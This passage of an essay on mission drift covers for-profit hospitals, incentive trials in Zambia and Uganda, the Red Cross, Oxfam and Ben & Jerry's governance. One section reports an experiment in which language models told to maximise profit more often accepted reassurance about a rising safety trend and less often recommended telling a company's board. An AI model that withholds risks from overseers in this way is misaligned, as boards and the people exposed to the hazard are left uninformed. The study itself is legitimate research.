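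How easily outsiders can see quality also matters. The Incidental Economist notes that studies of conversions in the 1990s generally found higher death rates, but Joynt and colleagues studied a period when the government had begun to publish hospitals' quality scores. Publicity may have discouraged harmful cuts. It can't be a complete safeguard, because the complications that Kannan and colleagues counted still rose, even though Medicare tracks them and pays less to hospitals that have many. The choice of measure matters too, since a study that looked only at deaths would have missed these complications.

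The most recent study, *Patient Outcomes and Nurse Understaffing in For-Profit Hospitals* (McHugh, Lasater and colleagues, 2026), compared 143 for-profit and 798 nonprofit hospitals in ten states, using data from 2024. After adjustment for differences between patients and hospitals, the 30-day death rate at for-profit hospitals was 0.48 percentage points higher for surgical patients and 1.13 points higher for medical patients. The researchers attribute 40 to 45% of these gaps to nurse staffing. At the for-profit hospitals, 71% of nurses said their workload was unsafe, compared with 54% at the nonprofits.

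This study looked at a single point in time, so it can't show that any hospital got worse after becoming for-profit, and nurses who dislike their employer may be more likely to call their workload unsafe. Nurse cuts also can't explain every result, because deaths rose at the privatised public hospitals without a fall in nursing staff. But the for-profit hospitals had an average operating margin of 6.9%, against a loss of 1.8% at the nonprofits, so on average they were better able to pay for more nurses. More than half of the nurses at the nonprofits also considered their workload unsafe, but this may be due more to a shortage of money than to any pursuit of profit.

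## Experiments that vary pay, recognition and purpose

Private equity firms choose which hospitals to buy, so the hospitals they own may differ from others in ways that no dataset records. Researchers can avoid this problem by assigning rewards at random. Workers who get a bonus should then be otherwise similar to those who don't, so a large difference in their work probably comes from the bonus. Three trials in Zambian and Ugandan health programmes used this method. One changed what people received for their work, and the other two changed what a job seemed to offer potential applicants.

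### Money and recognition

In *No margin, no mission?*, Ashraf, Bandiera and Jack (2014) compared money with public recognition. A health organisation in Lusaka, Zambia, was training hairdressers and barbers to talk to customers about HIV and sell them female condoms. The researchers randomly assigned offers to 205 neighbourhoods, with every salon in a neighbourhood getting the same offer, and 771 stylists came to the training. A pack of two condoms sold for 500 kwacha, a sixth of the usual haircut price. The table gives the estimated sales per stylist over the following year, excluding the 12 packs that everyone who joined had to buy at the start.

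| Group | Reward for each pack sold | Packs sold per stylist |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | None | 6.9 |
| Small margin | 50 kwacha | 7.7 |
| Large margin | 450 kwacha | 8.1 |
| Recognition | A star on a chart in the salon | 14.6 |

The stars doubled sales, while neither margin had a clear effect. The chart described the stars as the stylist's contribution to the health of the community, but it might have raised sales simply by advertising the condoms. To test this, the researchers gave half of the other salons a similar chart showing average sales in the area, and sales there did not rise. The stars also had a larger effect where more neighbouring salons were collecting them, which suggests that stylists cared how they compared with their peers.

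The trial is weak evidence about the effect of large payments. Even the top fifth of sellers on the large margin earned only about 3.5% of their annual income from condoms, and money did raise sales among the poorest stylists. As in the multitask model, a bonus may fail because it is too small to be worth the extra effort.

The experiment is better evidence on whether pay destroys people's concern for a cause. During the training, each stylist received 12,500 kwacha and could privately donate any part of it to a hospice for HIV patients. Those who gave more than the median later sold more condoms. They also responded more strongly to the stars and the large margin, so the rewards seem to have added to their motivation.

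Both rewards, however, were for work that served the mission. A stylist who wanted more stars had to sell more condoms, which was what the health organisation wanted. The trial did not test the effect of giving stars for something else, such as selling shampoo. A reward this effective could presumably draw people away from a mission if it were given for the wrong activity, so misplaced praise may be as great a risk to charities as money.

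Pay may also spoil the good reputation that people get from giving, because onlookers cannot tell whether someone paid to do a good deed is generous or greedy. Dan Ariely, Anat Bracha and Stephan Meier tested this in *Doing Good or Doing Well?* (2009). Their participants did a simple task to earn money for charity, with or without pay for themselves, and either in private or in front of others. The researchers concluded that pay is more likely to backfire when people give in public. Ashraf and colleagues estimated that paying people publicly reduced their effort by 0.16 standard deviations, enough to move an average participant from the 50th percentile to about the 44th.

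In Lusaka, the small margin could have reduced sales by at most about 0.12 standard deviations, so an effect as large as the one Ariely and colleagues found is unlikely there. But the salons did not display what stylists earned, and no group received both money and stars, so the trial cannot show whether pay would have made the stars less attractive. Rewards for good deeds don't always backfire. In a Swiss study by Lorenz Goette and Alois Stutzer, offering a lottery ticket worth about $4 raised blood donations by 12%.

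### Who applies for the job

The two recruitment trials looked at selection. *Financial Incentives as Signals* (Deserranno, 2019) studied it in rural Uganda, where BRAC, a large development organisation, was recruiting women as health promoters. Promoters visit homes and check on pregnant women and new mothers. BRAC does not pay them for this, but they keep a margin on the soap, salt and other goods they sell. Their earnings vary so much that BRAC could truthfully advertise very different figures.

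In an experiment in Uganda, 4,863 women in 315 communities saw one of three leaflets advertising jobs as community service providers. A lottery decided which leaflet each community got. One mentioned earnings of up to 200,000 shillings a month (about $59), another 30,000 shillings, and the third at least 7,000 (about $2). The job and its actual pay were the same everywhere. J-PAL's summary of the study, *Advertising Higher Earnings during Recruitment Processes for Community Service Providers in Uganda*, reports about three applicants per vacancy with the high-pay leaflet and two with the low-pay one.

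But the high figure put off many of the women BRAC most wanted. *Essays in Development Economics* (Deserranno, 2015), an earlier version of the study, found that women who had volunteered in health care were 36% less likely to apply when they saw the high-pay leaflet rather than the low-pay one, while women who had never volunteered were three times as likely to apply. When the researchers later asked recruits for a private donation to a public health charity, those who had joined through the high-pay leaflet gave 55% less. Those who had joined through the low-pay leaflet also carried out more checks on mothers and received better performance scores, according to J-PAL.

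The leaflets seem to have changed what women thought the job was. In a separate survey of 6,845 women, about 40% of those who saw the low-pay leaflet thought health promoters worked mainly to earn money, compared with about 47% of those who saw the high-pay one. BRAC was new to these communities, so the women had little other information to judge the job by.

After two years, recruits from the high-pay group were 14 percentage points more likely to have quit. Some of these women probably left because they had expected 200,000 shillings and earned far less, even if they cared about their neighbours' health. When Deserranno adjusted for how public-spirited the recruits were, the gap shrank by 40%, so public spirit, at least as she measured it, explains less than half of the difference.

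A trial in Zambia had a much more encouraging result. In 2010 the government created a post for community health assistants, who would replace informal health workers, many of them volunteers. Officials worried that a job with career prospects would attract people who cared less about their community. *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues, 2020) tested this with two recruitment posters. In 24 districts, the poster presented the job as a step toward becoming a nurse or clinical officer, and in another 24 it emphasised serving the community.

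The government hired 307 people who completed the training. All of them learned of the same promotion prospects during their year at the training school, so any later difference in their work should come from who had applied and been chosen. Recruits who had seen the career poster made 29% more household visits and held twice as many community meetings. In their areas, 30% more women gave birth at a health centre, and the share of young children who were underweight was 25% lower.

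Applicants who saw the career poster had better exam results and were more ambitious. They also scored lower on public spirit, but this difference could be due to chance. Ashraf and colleagues still describe them as less public-spirited on average, and explain why the best of them need not have been less public-spirited.

Suppose a health job pays $300 a month, people value the chance to help at up to $200 a month, and more talented people can earn more elsewhere. Someone who could earn $500 elsewhere will take the job only if she values helping at the full $200. If career prospects make the job worth another $100, the most talented person it can attract could earn $600 elsewhere, but she too must value helping at $200. The new applicants who care little about helping are less talented. For example, someone who could earn $400 elsewhere previously had to value helping at $100, but now need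 not value it at all. An employer who picks the most talented applicants can therefore gain skill without losing public spirit, while one who picks at random may lose some. The Zambian selection panels gave much more weight to skills than to public spirit.

### Why the results differ

The reward in Uganda came from selling household goods, the part of the job least related to health, so advertising high earnings made the job look commercial. In Zambia the reward was promotion to more senior health work, which might appeal to people who wanted to help patients as well as those who wanted a better salary.

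The Zambian poster also attracted more skilled applicants, but higher advertised pay in Uganda did not attract better-educated ones. Deserranno suggests that the women BRAC could recruit differed little in education and income, so there were few more skilled women for higher pay to attract. BRAC also had only two or three applicants for each vacancy, whereas the Zambian panels interviewed nearly five. BRAC looked for public-spirited candidates, but it could choose only from the women who applied.

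Two trials cannot establish which of these differences mattered most. The countries, employers and jobs differed, and BRAC recruited only women while most of the Zambian applicants were men. Ernesto Dal Bó, Frederico Finan and Martín Rossi found that higher salaries for government jobs drew better-qualified applicants who were just as public-spirited, which fits the Zambian pattern.

The results suggest that rewards are less risky for an organisation when people earn them by doing its mission well and when it has enough good applicants to choose from. Shares in an AI company only partly meet these conditions, because they can attract very talented people but rise in value with commercial success.

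### Language models told to put profit first

Companies now give some office work to language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, and researchers can run experiments by varying the models' instructions. For *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026), an experiment at MIT, Eric So asked eight models to act as a financial assistant at an invented maker of cleaning products. Each model read one document about a possible safety problem. In one of these documents, accidents had risen from one to two to four over three quarters, but the safety coordinator pointed out that the total was still below the threshold for telling the board.

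Some prompts included a paragraph that said the model's primary objective was to maximise profitability and that it should avoid both raising trivial issues and missing serious ones. Others also gave the costs of each mistake, and the rest had no such paragraph. With three documents, three kinds of prompt, eight models and 50 repetitions of each combination, the experiment had 3,600 trials. A panel of three language models, one of them also among the eight tested, judged whether each answer accepted the reassurance or flagged the problem.

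The basic profit instruction raised the share of lenient answers by 6.8 percentage points, and the version with costs raised it by 5.4 points. Models recommended telling the board in 74.4% of cases without the instruction and in 60.5% with the basic version. The effect varied widely between models. OpenAI's o4-mini and xAI's Grok 3 Mini shifted by more than 15 points, while models from Anthropic, Google and Alibaba barely changed. All eight models date from 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

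Business language in general, rather than profit in particular, may make some models more lenient. In a follow-up with four models, an instruction to maximise efficiency or growth raised leniency by 9.7 points, compared with 8.3 for profit. An instruction calling for "reasonable diligence" raised it by about 6 points, although that result could be due to chance. An instruction to focus only on safety made almost no difference.

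It is also open to dispute whether this counts as a failure of the models, since one could say they were doing as they were told. In reply, So argues that a model that merely followed instructions would also have responded to the safety objective. That isn't decisive, because the company policies in every prompt already called for telling the board about worrying safety trends, so the safety objective may have added little.

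He also cautions that the result applies only to borderline cases, since every model reported an obvious danger whatever its instructions. A real assistant would see many documents and have more information about the company. The models' severity ratings are hard to interpret too, because the form did not specify whether "severity" meant harm to people or to the business. In a small preliminary test, the effect on o4-mini fell from about 20 points to 3 when the model reasoned more.

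The experiment tests how models respond to instructions. The researcher supplied the profit objective, and the models earned nothing and had no founding purpose to abandon. The result is therefore not evidence that income changes an AI developer's conduct. It does suggest that if a company that already puts profit first relied on a susceptible model to decide what its board should see, the board might not hear about some risks.

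### From individuals to institutions

The hairdresser trial lasted one year, and the Ugandan study followed recruits for two. Changes in who joins an organisation can take much longer to have their full effect. Suppose 80 of a charity's 100 staff put the mission first, 20 randomly chosen people leave each year, and only half of their replacements put the mission first. After two years, about 69 of the 100 staff would put the mission first, and after ten years about 53 would. The outcome would be worse if the newcomers preferred to hire people like themselves, and better if the remaining staff noticed the change and screened applicants more carefully. A two-year trial would not show which of these happens.

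People in an institution can also stand to gain far more money than the participants in any of these trials. The stylists could earn at most 450 kwacha on a pack of condoms, while the directors and managers of Compartamos held shares worth more than $350 million when the bank went public. People who turn down a small reward may accept a much larger one, and we cannot learn from these trials how many would.

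Participants in a trial also cannot change the rewards they are offered. A stylist in Lusaka could sell more or fewer condoms, but she could not change what earned her stars. The board of an institution can decide what counts as success, set the chief executive's pay and rewrite the mission. People who have done well under one set of rewards may gain enough influence to extend it, or committed staff may persuade the board to abolish it. Competitors may also force the board to make changes, as they seem to have done at nonprofit hospitals with many for-profit neighbours. To study these processes, researchers need records that follow whole organisations over many years.

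## Investigations and field studies of charities: publicity, donors and control

A charity's accounts and tax filings show its income, but not whether managers chose a project because it would look good on television or whether the same few people have run the charity for twenty years. Evidence on publicity and power comes mostly from leaked emails, official inquiries and close studies of single organisations. The American Red Cross is a useful case because reporters obtained its internal documents on two disasters. It has a charter from Congress and works alongside the federal government, so its name brings in donations whenever a disaster is in the news.

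### The Red Cross after Hurricane Sandy

Hurricane Sandy hit New York and New Jersey in October 2012, and the Red Cross raised $312 million for the victims. Two weeks after the storm, its chief executive, Gail McGovern, called the relief effort "near flawless". At a private meeting that December, senior officials admitted that "multiple systems failed", according to the minutes. ProPublica's *The Red Cross' Secret Disaster*, a 2014 investigation with the broadcaster NPR, draws on those minutes, internal emails and interviews with relief workers. In one internal presentation, staff listed national headquarters as the first hindrance to their work, partly for "diverting assets for public relation purposes".

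Four days after the storm, 15 Red Cross emergency vehicles were at a press conference on Staten Island while people in the Rockaways, a badly flooded part of Queens, had no food or clean water. Richard Rieckenberg, who helped run the relief effort, says these were 40% of those available. The Red Cross disputes the percentage but could not say how many vehicles it had. It also says that the vehicles were handing out supplies, that a local politician had asked for them and that somebody else organised the press conference. The vehicles could have been both useful and a backdrop, and nobody measured how much more good they would have done elsewhere.

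Rieckenberg estimated that three in every ten meals were already going to waste because the charity didn't know where the hungry people were. Headquarters nevertheless told a caterer to increase production from 20,000 meals a day to 220,000. By his account, the caterer delivered 70,000 pastries the next morning at about $7 each, and half of them went to waste, a loss of roughly $245,000. The order could have been driven by panic rather than vanity, since people were going hungry. But in an email that November, Rieckenberg wrote that when he warned his superiors that a feeding plan would not help victims, they replied that it would make the charity look best to local politicians. The email is better evidence than a later interview because he wrote it within weeks of the storm, long before the investigation came out, but it is still one man's account of a conversation.

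Rieckenberg and a driver both describe an order in Mississippi two months earlier, after Hurricane Isaac, to send out trucks with little or nothing in them. Rieckenberg says there were 80 trucks, and that the official responsible expected a visit from senior Red Cross managers and wanted to impress them. If so, the official was trying to impress superiors, which could also happen in a charity that never asks the public for money.

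Much of what went wrong had more ordinary causes. Nearly two-thirds of the Sandy volunteers had never worked on a large disaster before, and the charity had laid off staff and closed local chapters after several years of deficits. The Red Cross denied basing decisions on public relations and called the investigation "distorted and inaccurate", according to WGBH's *Red Cross Responds to NPR/ProPublica Report on Storm Response Inefficiencies* (2014).

 

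These failures count as drift only if the charity had once done better. McGovern, who had taught marketing and called the Red Cross "a brand to die for", took over in 2008, but the charity had already been through scandals after the attacks of September 2001 and Hurricane Katrina. The closest evidence to a before-and-after comparison comes from Rieckenberg. The Red Cross kept about 460 volunteers in Tampa during the 2012 Republican convention, even after forecasts showed that Isaac would miss the city. Rieckenberg said this was the first time in his experience that the people running relief did not have the final say over where volunteers went. The Red Cross says it was following early forecasts and that the convention did not affect its decision.

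### The money for Haiti

After the earthquake in Haiti in January 2010, the Red Cross raised about $488 million. ProPublica's *How the Red Cross Raised Half a Billion Dollars for Haiti*, published with NPR in 2015, reports that the charity kept asking for money after it had enough for emergency relief, whereas Doctors Without Borders stopped. The donations helped the Red Cross erase a deficit of more than $100 million. This looks more like goal displacement than anything in the Sandy investigation, because the charity was raising money for work it didn't know how to do. It planned 700 homes in one neighbourhood of Port-au-Prince but built none there, and it built only six permanent homes in the whole country. Disputes over land ownership held up every aid group, but the others together built 9,000.

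The evidence that publicity drove these decisions is weaker. Lee Malany, who ran the shelter programme, remembers a 2010 meeting at which officials wanted to know which projects would bring good publicity, not which would provide the most homes. The Red Cross says it never put publicity ahead of aid.

The "six homes" in the headline also misled people. *Case Study*, a book chapter on the story, reports that The Washington Post divided the whole $500 million by six to get $83.3 million a house. Only about $170 million went to shelter, and the charity says it repaired 4,000 homes and gave several thousand families temporary ones. The charity's own publicity was no more careful, since the 130,000 people it claimed to have provided with homes included some who had only been trained in how to build.

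Senator Charles Grassley then opened an inquiry. Grassley (2016), in *Investigation of the American Red Cross*, gives figures from which one can work out what happened to each donated dollar:

| Use | Cents per dollar |
|---|---|
| Management, general costs and fundraising | 9.0 |
| The Red Cross's own programme costs, such as staff and travel | 14.3 |
| Contingency for liabilities | 2.1 |
| Grants to partner organisations | 74.6 |

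McGovern had promised that 91 cents of every dollar would go to Haiti. In *Red Cross Responds to Grassley Memo*, the American Red Cross (2016) insists that this was true, because staff who run and check projects are part of the aid. Grassley complains that the charity could not tell him what any single project had cost or how much it had spent on oversight. Many partners also kept 6.5% of their grants for overheads, which would leave about 70 cents for the work. This is not proof of waste, since a charity that handed out grants without checking on them would have lower costs and probably more fraud. The Red Cross points out that Grassley reported no fraud in Haiti.

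His memo takes its claims about publicity from the ProPublica and NPR reports and does not independently confirm them. It adds more on control. In 2014 McGovern asked a congressman to consider ending an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, and her general counsel disputed the office's legal authority to conduct it. The auditors eventually dropped the charity's internal oversight from their review. The Red Cross replied that the law limits such audits to the charity's role in federal programmes, and that this one was taking up staff time in hurricane season.

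Grassley also found that the Red Cross's internal investigations unit had shrunk from about 65 people after Katrina to three. The charity says it had far more to investigate then and that complaints have since fallen. Katrina is an unfair baseline, but only two of the three staff conducted investigations, in an organisation with more than 26,000 employees.

The Red Cross board stood by McGovern, partly because she had turned a $200 million annual deficit into a slight surplus, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Amid Capitol Hill Criticism, Red Cross Board 100 Percent Confident in CEO*. The board was sensible to value solvency, since a bankrupt charity can't help anyone, but it also signalled to future chief executives what it rewards. The inquiry did lead the Red Cross to start publishing the budget of each Haiti project and to rewrite contracts that had stopped it from disclosing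 grants without its partners' permission.

### Oxfam and the cost of disclosure

A charity can also protect its brand by keeping quiet. Staff of Oxfam GB, the British arm of the aid organisation, committed sexual misconduct in Haiti after the same earthquake. After an internal inquiry in 2011, Oxfam dismissed four people and three others resigned. The story made headlines only in February 2018.

The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, reported in June 2019 that Oxfam had been less frank with donors and the Commission than it should have been, and that a desire to protect its reputation and its relations with donors had at times influenced what it disclosed. Oxfam had not adequately checked whether any of the victims were children. *Oxfam* (Edwards, 2019) describes how the charity let its country director leave with dignity, to avoid disrupting the programme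 and damaging its reputation, but dismissed junior staff accused of similar conduct. Oxfam also put other charities' beneficiaries at risk because, according to Hind in *An alternative perspective to the regulator's inquiry report on Oxfam*, it failed to warn other aid agencies about people who had left, and some of those people found work there.

The Commission did not accuse Oxfam of a cover-up, and it described the influence of reputation as an "impression". Purkis and Kennedy, in *Rough Justice*, argue that nothing in the report shows anyone at Oxfam valuing the charity above the people it served. They add that the Commission had its own reputation to defend, because Oxfam had told it that staff had lost their jobs for sexual misconduct, and Oxfam had invited further questions. Purkis had reviewed Oxfam's governance as a consultant, so he knew the charity well but was not fully independent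 of it. He has a point that the Commission's headlines went further than its findings. The director's exit is harder to reconcile with his argument, although one motive for it, keeping the programme running, served the mission. Oxfam GB accepted the findings and conceded that its 2011 investigation and reporting were flawed.

Oxfam's losses after 2018 suggest why disclosure might have looked dangerous. Edwards reports that Oxfam lost one in ten of its regular donors, had to cut costs by £16 million and stopped bidding for British government contracts, which had provided about 8% of its income. Some of those donors may have left because of the secrecy, though, so Oxfam might have lost less if it had given an honest account in 2011.

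Suppose disclosure would cost a charity £5 million, and concealment would cost £20 million if it were exposed. In purely financial terms, concealment is the better choice whenever the chance of exposure is below 25%. It is even more attractive to a manager who expects to leave before any exposure, much as Stein's managers care less about profits that will arrive after they have sold their shares. Oxfam's chief executive in 2011 left in 2013, according to Civil Society's *Charity Commission publishes highly critical report about culture and safeguarding at Oxfam* (2019), and her successor resigned over the scandal. The incentive existed, though that doesn't mean anyone made this calculation.

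### How charities end up under investigation

Investigators with access to documents can establish who gave an order, what that person knew and what reason they gave at the time, none of which a survey can establish reliably. But they cannot say how common the behaviour is, because they don't choose their cases at random. If 40 of 400 relief charities divert vehicles for publicity, and whistleblowers call a reporter from 10 of those 40 and from 5 of the other 360, the reporter will look into 15 charities and find diversion at 10 of them. Readers who judge by the published stories will think that most charities do it, when only 10% do.

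Fame makes the bias worse, since a scandal at the Red Cross is national news and one at a small food bank isn't. Candour also makes it worse, because much of the best evidence against the Red Cross comes from documents it wrote to learn from its own mistakes, and a charity that never wrote any would have given reporters less to work with. But successful concealment never becomes a scandal, so the published cases may also understate the problem. A separate commission appointed by Oxfam International thought that sexual misconduct was a much wider problem in the aid sector, so Oxfam may have been no worse than others. To find out, a regulator would have to inspect charities chosen at random and publish all the results, including the unremarkable ones.

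### What donors reward

*The NGO Scramble* (Cooley and Ron, 2002) explains why aid groups might routinely hide failure. Governments and international agencies often hire them on short, renewable contracts, and many groups compete for each one. For example, a group with a $3 million annual contract might discover that local officials are stealing supplies. If reporting the theft cuts its chance of renewal from 90% to 50%, reporting loses it $1.2 million on average. The prediction resembles that of resource dependence theory, but here competition among recipients adds to the donor's influence.

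Wilson Quarterly's *Too Much of a Good Thing?* describes three case studies, on economic aid in Kyrgyzstan, prisoners of war in Bosnia and the refugee camps around Goma, in what was then Zaire. Donors often asked the recipients of aid whether a project should continue, which made contractors reluctant to report the recipients' failings. In Goma, Hutu fighters used the camps as a haven after the Rwandan genocide of 1994. When one aid group considered a boycott, another quickly made it known that it would take over the contract. The first group would therefore have lost its income by leaving, with no effect on the fighters.

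Staying was not necessarily drift, because the camps also held many civilians who needed food. But aid groups could leave despite the competition, as the French section of Doctors Without Borders did in November 1994. That kind of sacrifice suggests a mission was really binding. Cooley and Ron chose cases that illustrate their argument and did not compare short contracts with long ones, so the size of the effect is unknown. They recommend that donors offer longer contracts or ones they cannot revoke, and that aid groups look for other sources of money, such as churches.

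Ordinary donors create a different pressure, because they dislike paying for overheads. In a 2014 experiment, Uri Gneezy, Elizabeth Keenan and Ayelet Gneezy had a charity write to 40,000 potential donors. Some letters explained that a large gift had already covered the project's overheads, while others described a gift of the same size as seed money. Compared with the seed-money letters, the overhead letters raised the share of people who gave by 80% and the total donated by 75%. The charity had the same amount of money either way, so donors were reacting to what they thought their own contribution would buy.

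In 2009 Ann Goggins Gregory and Don Howard described a cycle this can lead to, which they called the nonprofit starvation cycle. Funders expect unrealistically low overheads, charities cut them or under-report them, and the low figures then reinforce funders' expectations. Overheads pay for the people who catch abuse and fraud, so pressure to cut them can harm the mission even as it moves money toward programmes. The Charity Commission found that between 2015 and 2017 Oxfam spent too little on protecting people, given the risks of its work, and warned in its report that such protection "is not an overhead to be minimised". Neither that inquiry nor Grassley's established that fear of donors had kept these teams small, though the experiment makes it a plausible motive.

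### Whether leaders take over

Robert Michels, in his 1911 book on socialist parties, thought that a few people would end up controlling any large organisation, even one devoted to democracy. He called this the iron law of oligarchy. His main example was the German Social Democratic Party. Thousands of members cannot run a party together, so they appoint full-time officials. The officials learn the procedures and control the funds and the party newspaper, while most members are busy or grateful to have somebody else do the work. Officials who owe their income and standing to the party then become cautious and protect it, even at the expense of the revolution it was meant to bring about.

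He claimed that a few people take control and that they use it for their own ends. Only the second claim amounts to mission drift, and it is much harder to test. Aaron Shaw and Benjamin Mako Hill tested mainly the first in 2014, using 683 wikis, which are websites that volunteers write and edit together. Wikis suit this test because their software records every edit and appointment. As the wikis grew, they became less likely to appoint new administrators, and the existing ones did more of the administrative work and more often undid edits by experienced contributors who were not administrators.

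This is good evidence that control can become entrenched even where nobody draws a salary, but weaker evidence of self-interest. Administrators who reject more edits may be defending their position or keeping a popular site accurate, and Shaw and Hill did not measure whether readers were worse off.

Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman had already studied an exception in *Union Democracy* (1956). The International Typographical Union, which represented American printers, had two internal parties that competed for office, and the party in power regularly lost. Officials earned little more than working printers, so a defeated president could return to his trade without losing much income. Printers also worked odd hours and spent their free time together in clubs, where an opposition could organise without the leaders' permission. The researchers chose this one union because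 it was unusual, so the study cannot show how often organisations escape Michels's law. It does show that the law has exceptions, and it suggests asking what leaders lose when they lose office and whether anyone can remove them. The same questions can be asked of a company whose founders hold a large share of the votes, as they have been of Anthropic.

### The March of Dimes after polio

An organisation's tendency to keep itself going is easiest to see once it has achieved its goal. Franklin Roosevelt founded the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis in 1938 to fight polio, and it became known by the name of its fundraising campaign, the March of Dimes. It paid for much of the work behind Jonas Salk's vaccine, which a huge trial in 1954 showed to be effective. Reported cases in the United States fell from about 58,000 in 1952 to fewer than 6,000 in 1957. That year the sociologist David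 Sills argued in *The Volunteers*, his study of the foundation, that it was well placed to take up new goals. In 1958 it added birth defects and arthritis to its work.

One can read this as drift. The foundation was created to defeat polio, and if it had closed, the staff would have lost their jobs and the leaders their standing, so they had a strong reason to find another disease. On the other reading, the foundation had succeeded, and breaking up its national network of volunteers would have been wasteful because another cause would have needed years to build one. It later campaigned for women to take folic acid, which prevents many cases of spina bifida.

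Whether this was mission drift depends largely on how broadly one states the original purpose. The change was a departure from ending polio, but hardly one from protecting children against crippling disease. Unlike the invented clinic that turned away uninsured patients, the foundation was not leaving behind a growing number of people in need, although those already paralysed by polio still needed care. Nobody can observe where the donations would have gone if the foundation had closed. At least it announced the new cause, so donors who cared only about polio could stop giving.

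## Case histories of companies that tried to bind themselves to a mission

The leaders of the March of Dimes were free to choose a new cause after the polio vaccine succeeded. Some company founders have tried to deny their successors that freedom by installing independent directors, seeking certification or putting the shares in a trust. These safeguards are tested only when the mission costs the owners money, so years when it costs them nothing are weak evidence that the safeguards work.

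### Ben & Jerry's

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978. They sold it to the consumer goods group Unilever in 2000, after the ice cream company's share price had fallen by nearly half. The legal scholars Antony Page and Robert Katz argued in 2012 that the founders could have refused the sale by using their extra votes and other takeover defences, contrary to the popular account that the law forced them to take the highest bid. The founders' control was a strong safeguard for the company's mission, but it depended on their wanting to keep that control.

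Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, describe the unusual agreement under which Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's. Unilever chose the chief executive and ran the company's finances and operations. Independent directors held nine of the 11 board seats. They elected their own successors, and only they could remove one another. The board was primarily responsible for the social mission and the brand's integrity, and it could block uses of the trademark that it reasonably thought inconsistent with the brand. It also decided which causes received the company's donations, but Unilever was required to keep donating for only the first ten years.

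For two decades the two sides settled their disputes in private, though the directors considered suing Unilever during that time. According to the directors' own lawsuit, the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, in 2008, and Unilever kept it open after they objected that closing it would devastate the local economy. If that account is right, the agreement made Unilever give up money for the mission.

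The dispute that became public was about Israel, where Avi Zinger had held a licence to make and sell Ben & Jerry's ice cream since the late 1980s. He also sold it in Israeli settlements in the occupied West Bank. In July 2021 the company announced, at the insistence of the board and its chair, Anuradha Mittal, that it would not renew his licence when it expired at the end of 2022. The chief executive added a sentence saying that Ben & Jerry's would stay in Israel under a different arrangement, and the board publicly rejected it. Fried and Reiter point out that Israeli law bars companies from refusing to sell in particular places, so Ben & Jerry's probably could not have left the settlements without leaving Israel.

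At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell their Unilever shares, and Zinger sued. In June 2022 Unilever settled by giving him the rights to the business, including the Hebrew and Arabic versions of the name, so he can sell the ice cream in Israel and the settlements indefinitely. The directors sued Unilever the next month and again in 2024. In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream brands into a separate company, Magnum. Around the same time, Magnum imposed a retroactive nine-year term limit that disqualified Mittal and two other independent directors. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct.

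### Guardians who do too little or too much

Fried and Reiter use the term guardians for such directors, who choose their own successors and can override investors for the sake of a mission. Critics usually argue that guardians will do too little. As in the multitask problem, a company can reward profit more easily than benefit to society. Investors, business partners and staff who own shares press for growth, and the guardians have little to gain by resisting.

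Fried and Reiter warn of the opposite danger. Guardians answer only to themselves, so they may pursue their own reading of the mission at great cost to investors and still defeat their own aim. In their view, the Ben & Jerry's directors wanted to stop sales of the ice cream in the settlements and ended up with a seller they could never remove. Their other example is OpenAI's board crisis of 2023.

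If nobody can remove the guardians of a company's mission, they can resist pressure to do too little, but nobody can stop them from doing too much. A power to remove them, such as Anthropic's investors have over its trust, provides a check on foolish decisions, but investors may also be tempted to use it against wise decisions that are expensive.

Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes. That is no reason to dismiss his argument, but some of the harm it describes is hard to attribute to the directors. Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value around the time of the announcement, but it also published disappointing results then, as rising commodity prices reduced its margins. The chief executive who left in the following years had also failed in a bid for GSK's consumer health business. The states clearly sold their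 shares in response to the announcement, but New York's fund, for example, held $111 million of Unilever shares, less than 0.1% of the company.

Whether the directors defeated their own aim depends on what would have happened if they had stayed silent. Unilever would presumably have renewed the licence, and the sales would have continued anyway. By speaking out, the directors lost the chance to stop the sales later, and eventually their seats. They also gained two commitments from Unilever, which promised in a settlement to give $5 million to human rights groups and later agreed to spend $2 million a year on Palestinian almonds or the farmers who grow them. The two sides then fought over those promises, and an arbitrator found that Unilever had reasonably rejected the first groups Mittal chose.

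It is also unclear whether the boycott was part of the mission. Fried and Reiter think it wasn't, since the company's listed priorities were issues like sustainability and opposing growth hormones for cows, and its articles called the mission "nonpartisan". But the same articles referred to eliminating injustice in international communities, and the agreement allowed the objectives to evolve if they stayed consistent with the historical mission. Each side could therefore accuse the other of drift. The directors had also been choosing their own successors for 20 years, so their choices could have changed how the board read the mission without any financial reward.

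Ben & Jerry's independent directors accuse its owner, Unilever, of suppressing statements about Gaza and Donald Trump and of ousting a chief executive who supported the company's activism. Unilever denies censoring anyone and says he resigned voluntarily, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026). *Social Mission Impossible* (2024), a law review comment, supports the directors' general complaint, arguing that a subsidiary with a social mission is dangerously exposed to an unchecked parent company with other motives.

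On 21 August 2026 a federal judge dismissed seven of the lawsuit's ten claims and part of an eighth. He held that the 2000 agreement gave the independent directors no right to sue on the company's behalf, even over the appointment and removal of directors. They may still pursue the missed payments and challenge the new rules on who can serve. Because this reasoning is about who may sue, it doesn't settle whether Unilever censored anyone. The directors had wide formal powers but limited means of enforcing them, which is also the weak point of the public benefit corporation.

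Magnum has since filed counterclaims against Mittal, accusing her of abusive behaviour and of channelling about $350,000 from the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, the company's charity, to a nonprofit she had founded. Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026) reports that her lawyer calls this part of a campaign to intimidate her over her support for Palestinian rights. These are allegations in a bitter lawsuit, but they illustrate how people with no stake in a company's profits may still have other interests in running it.

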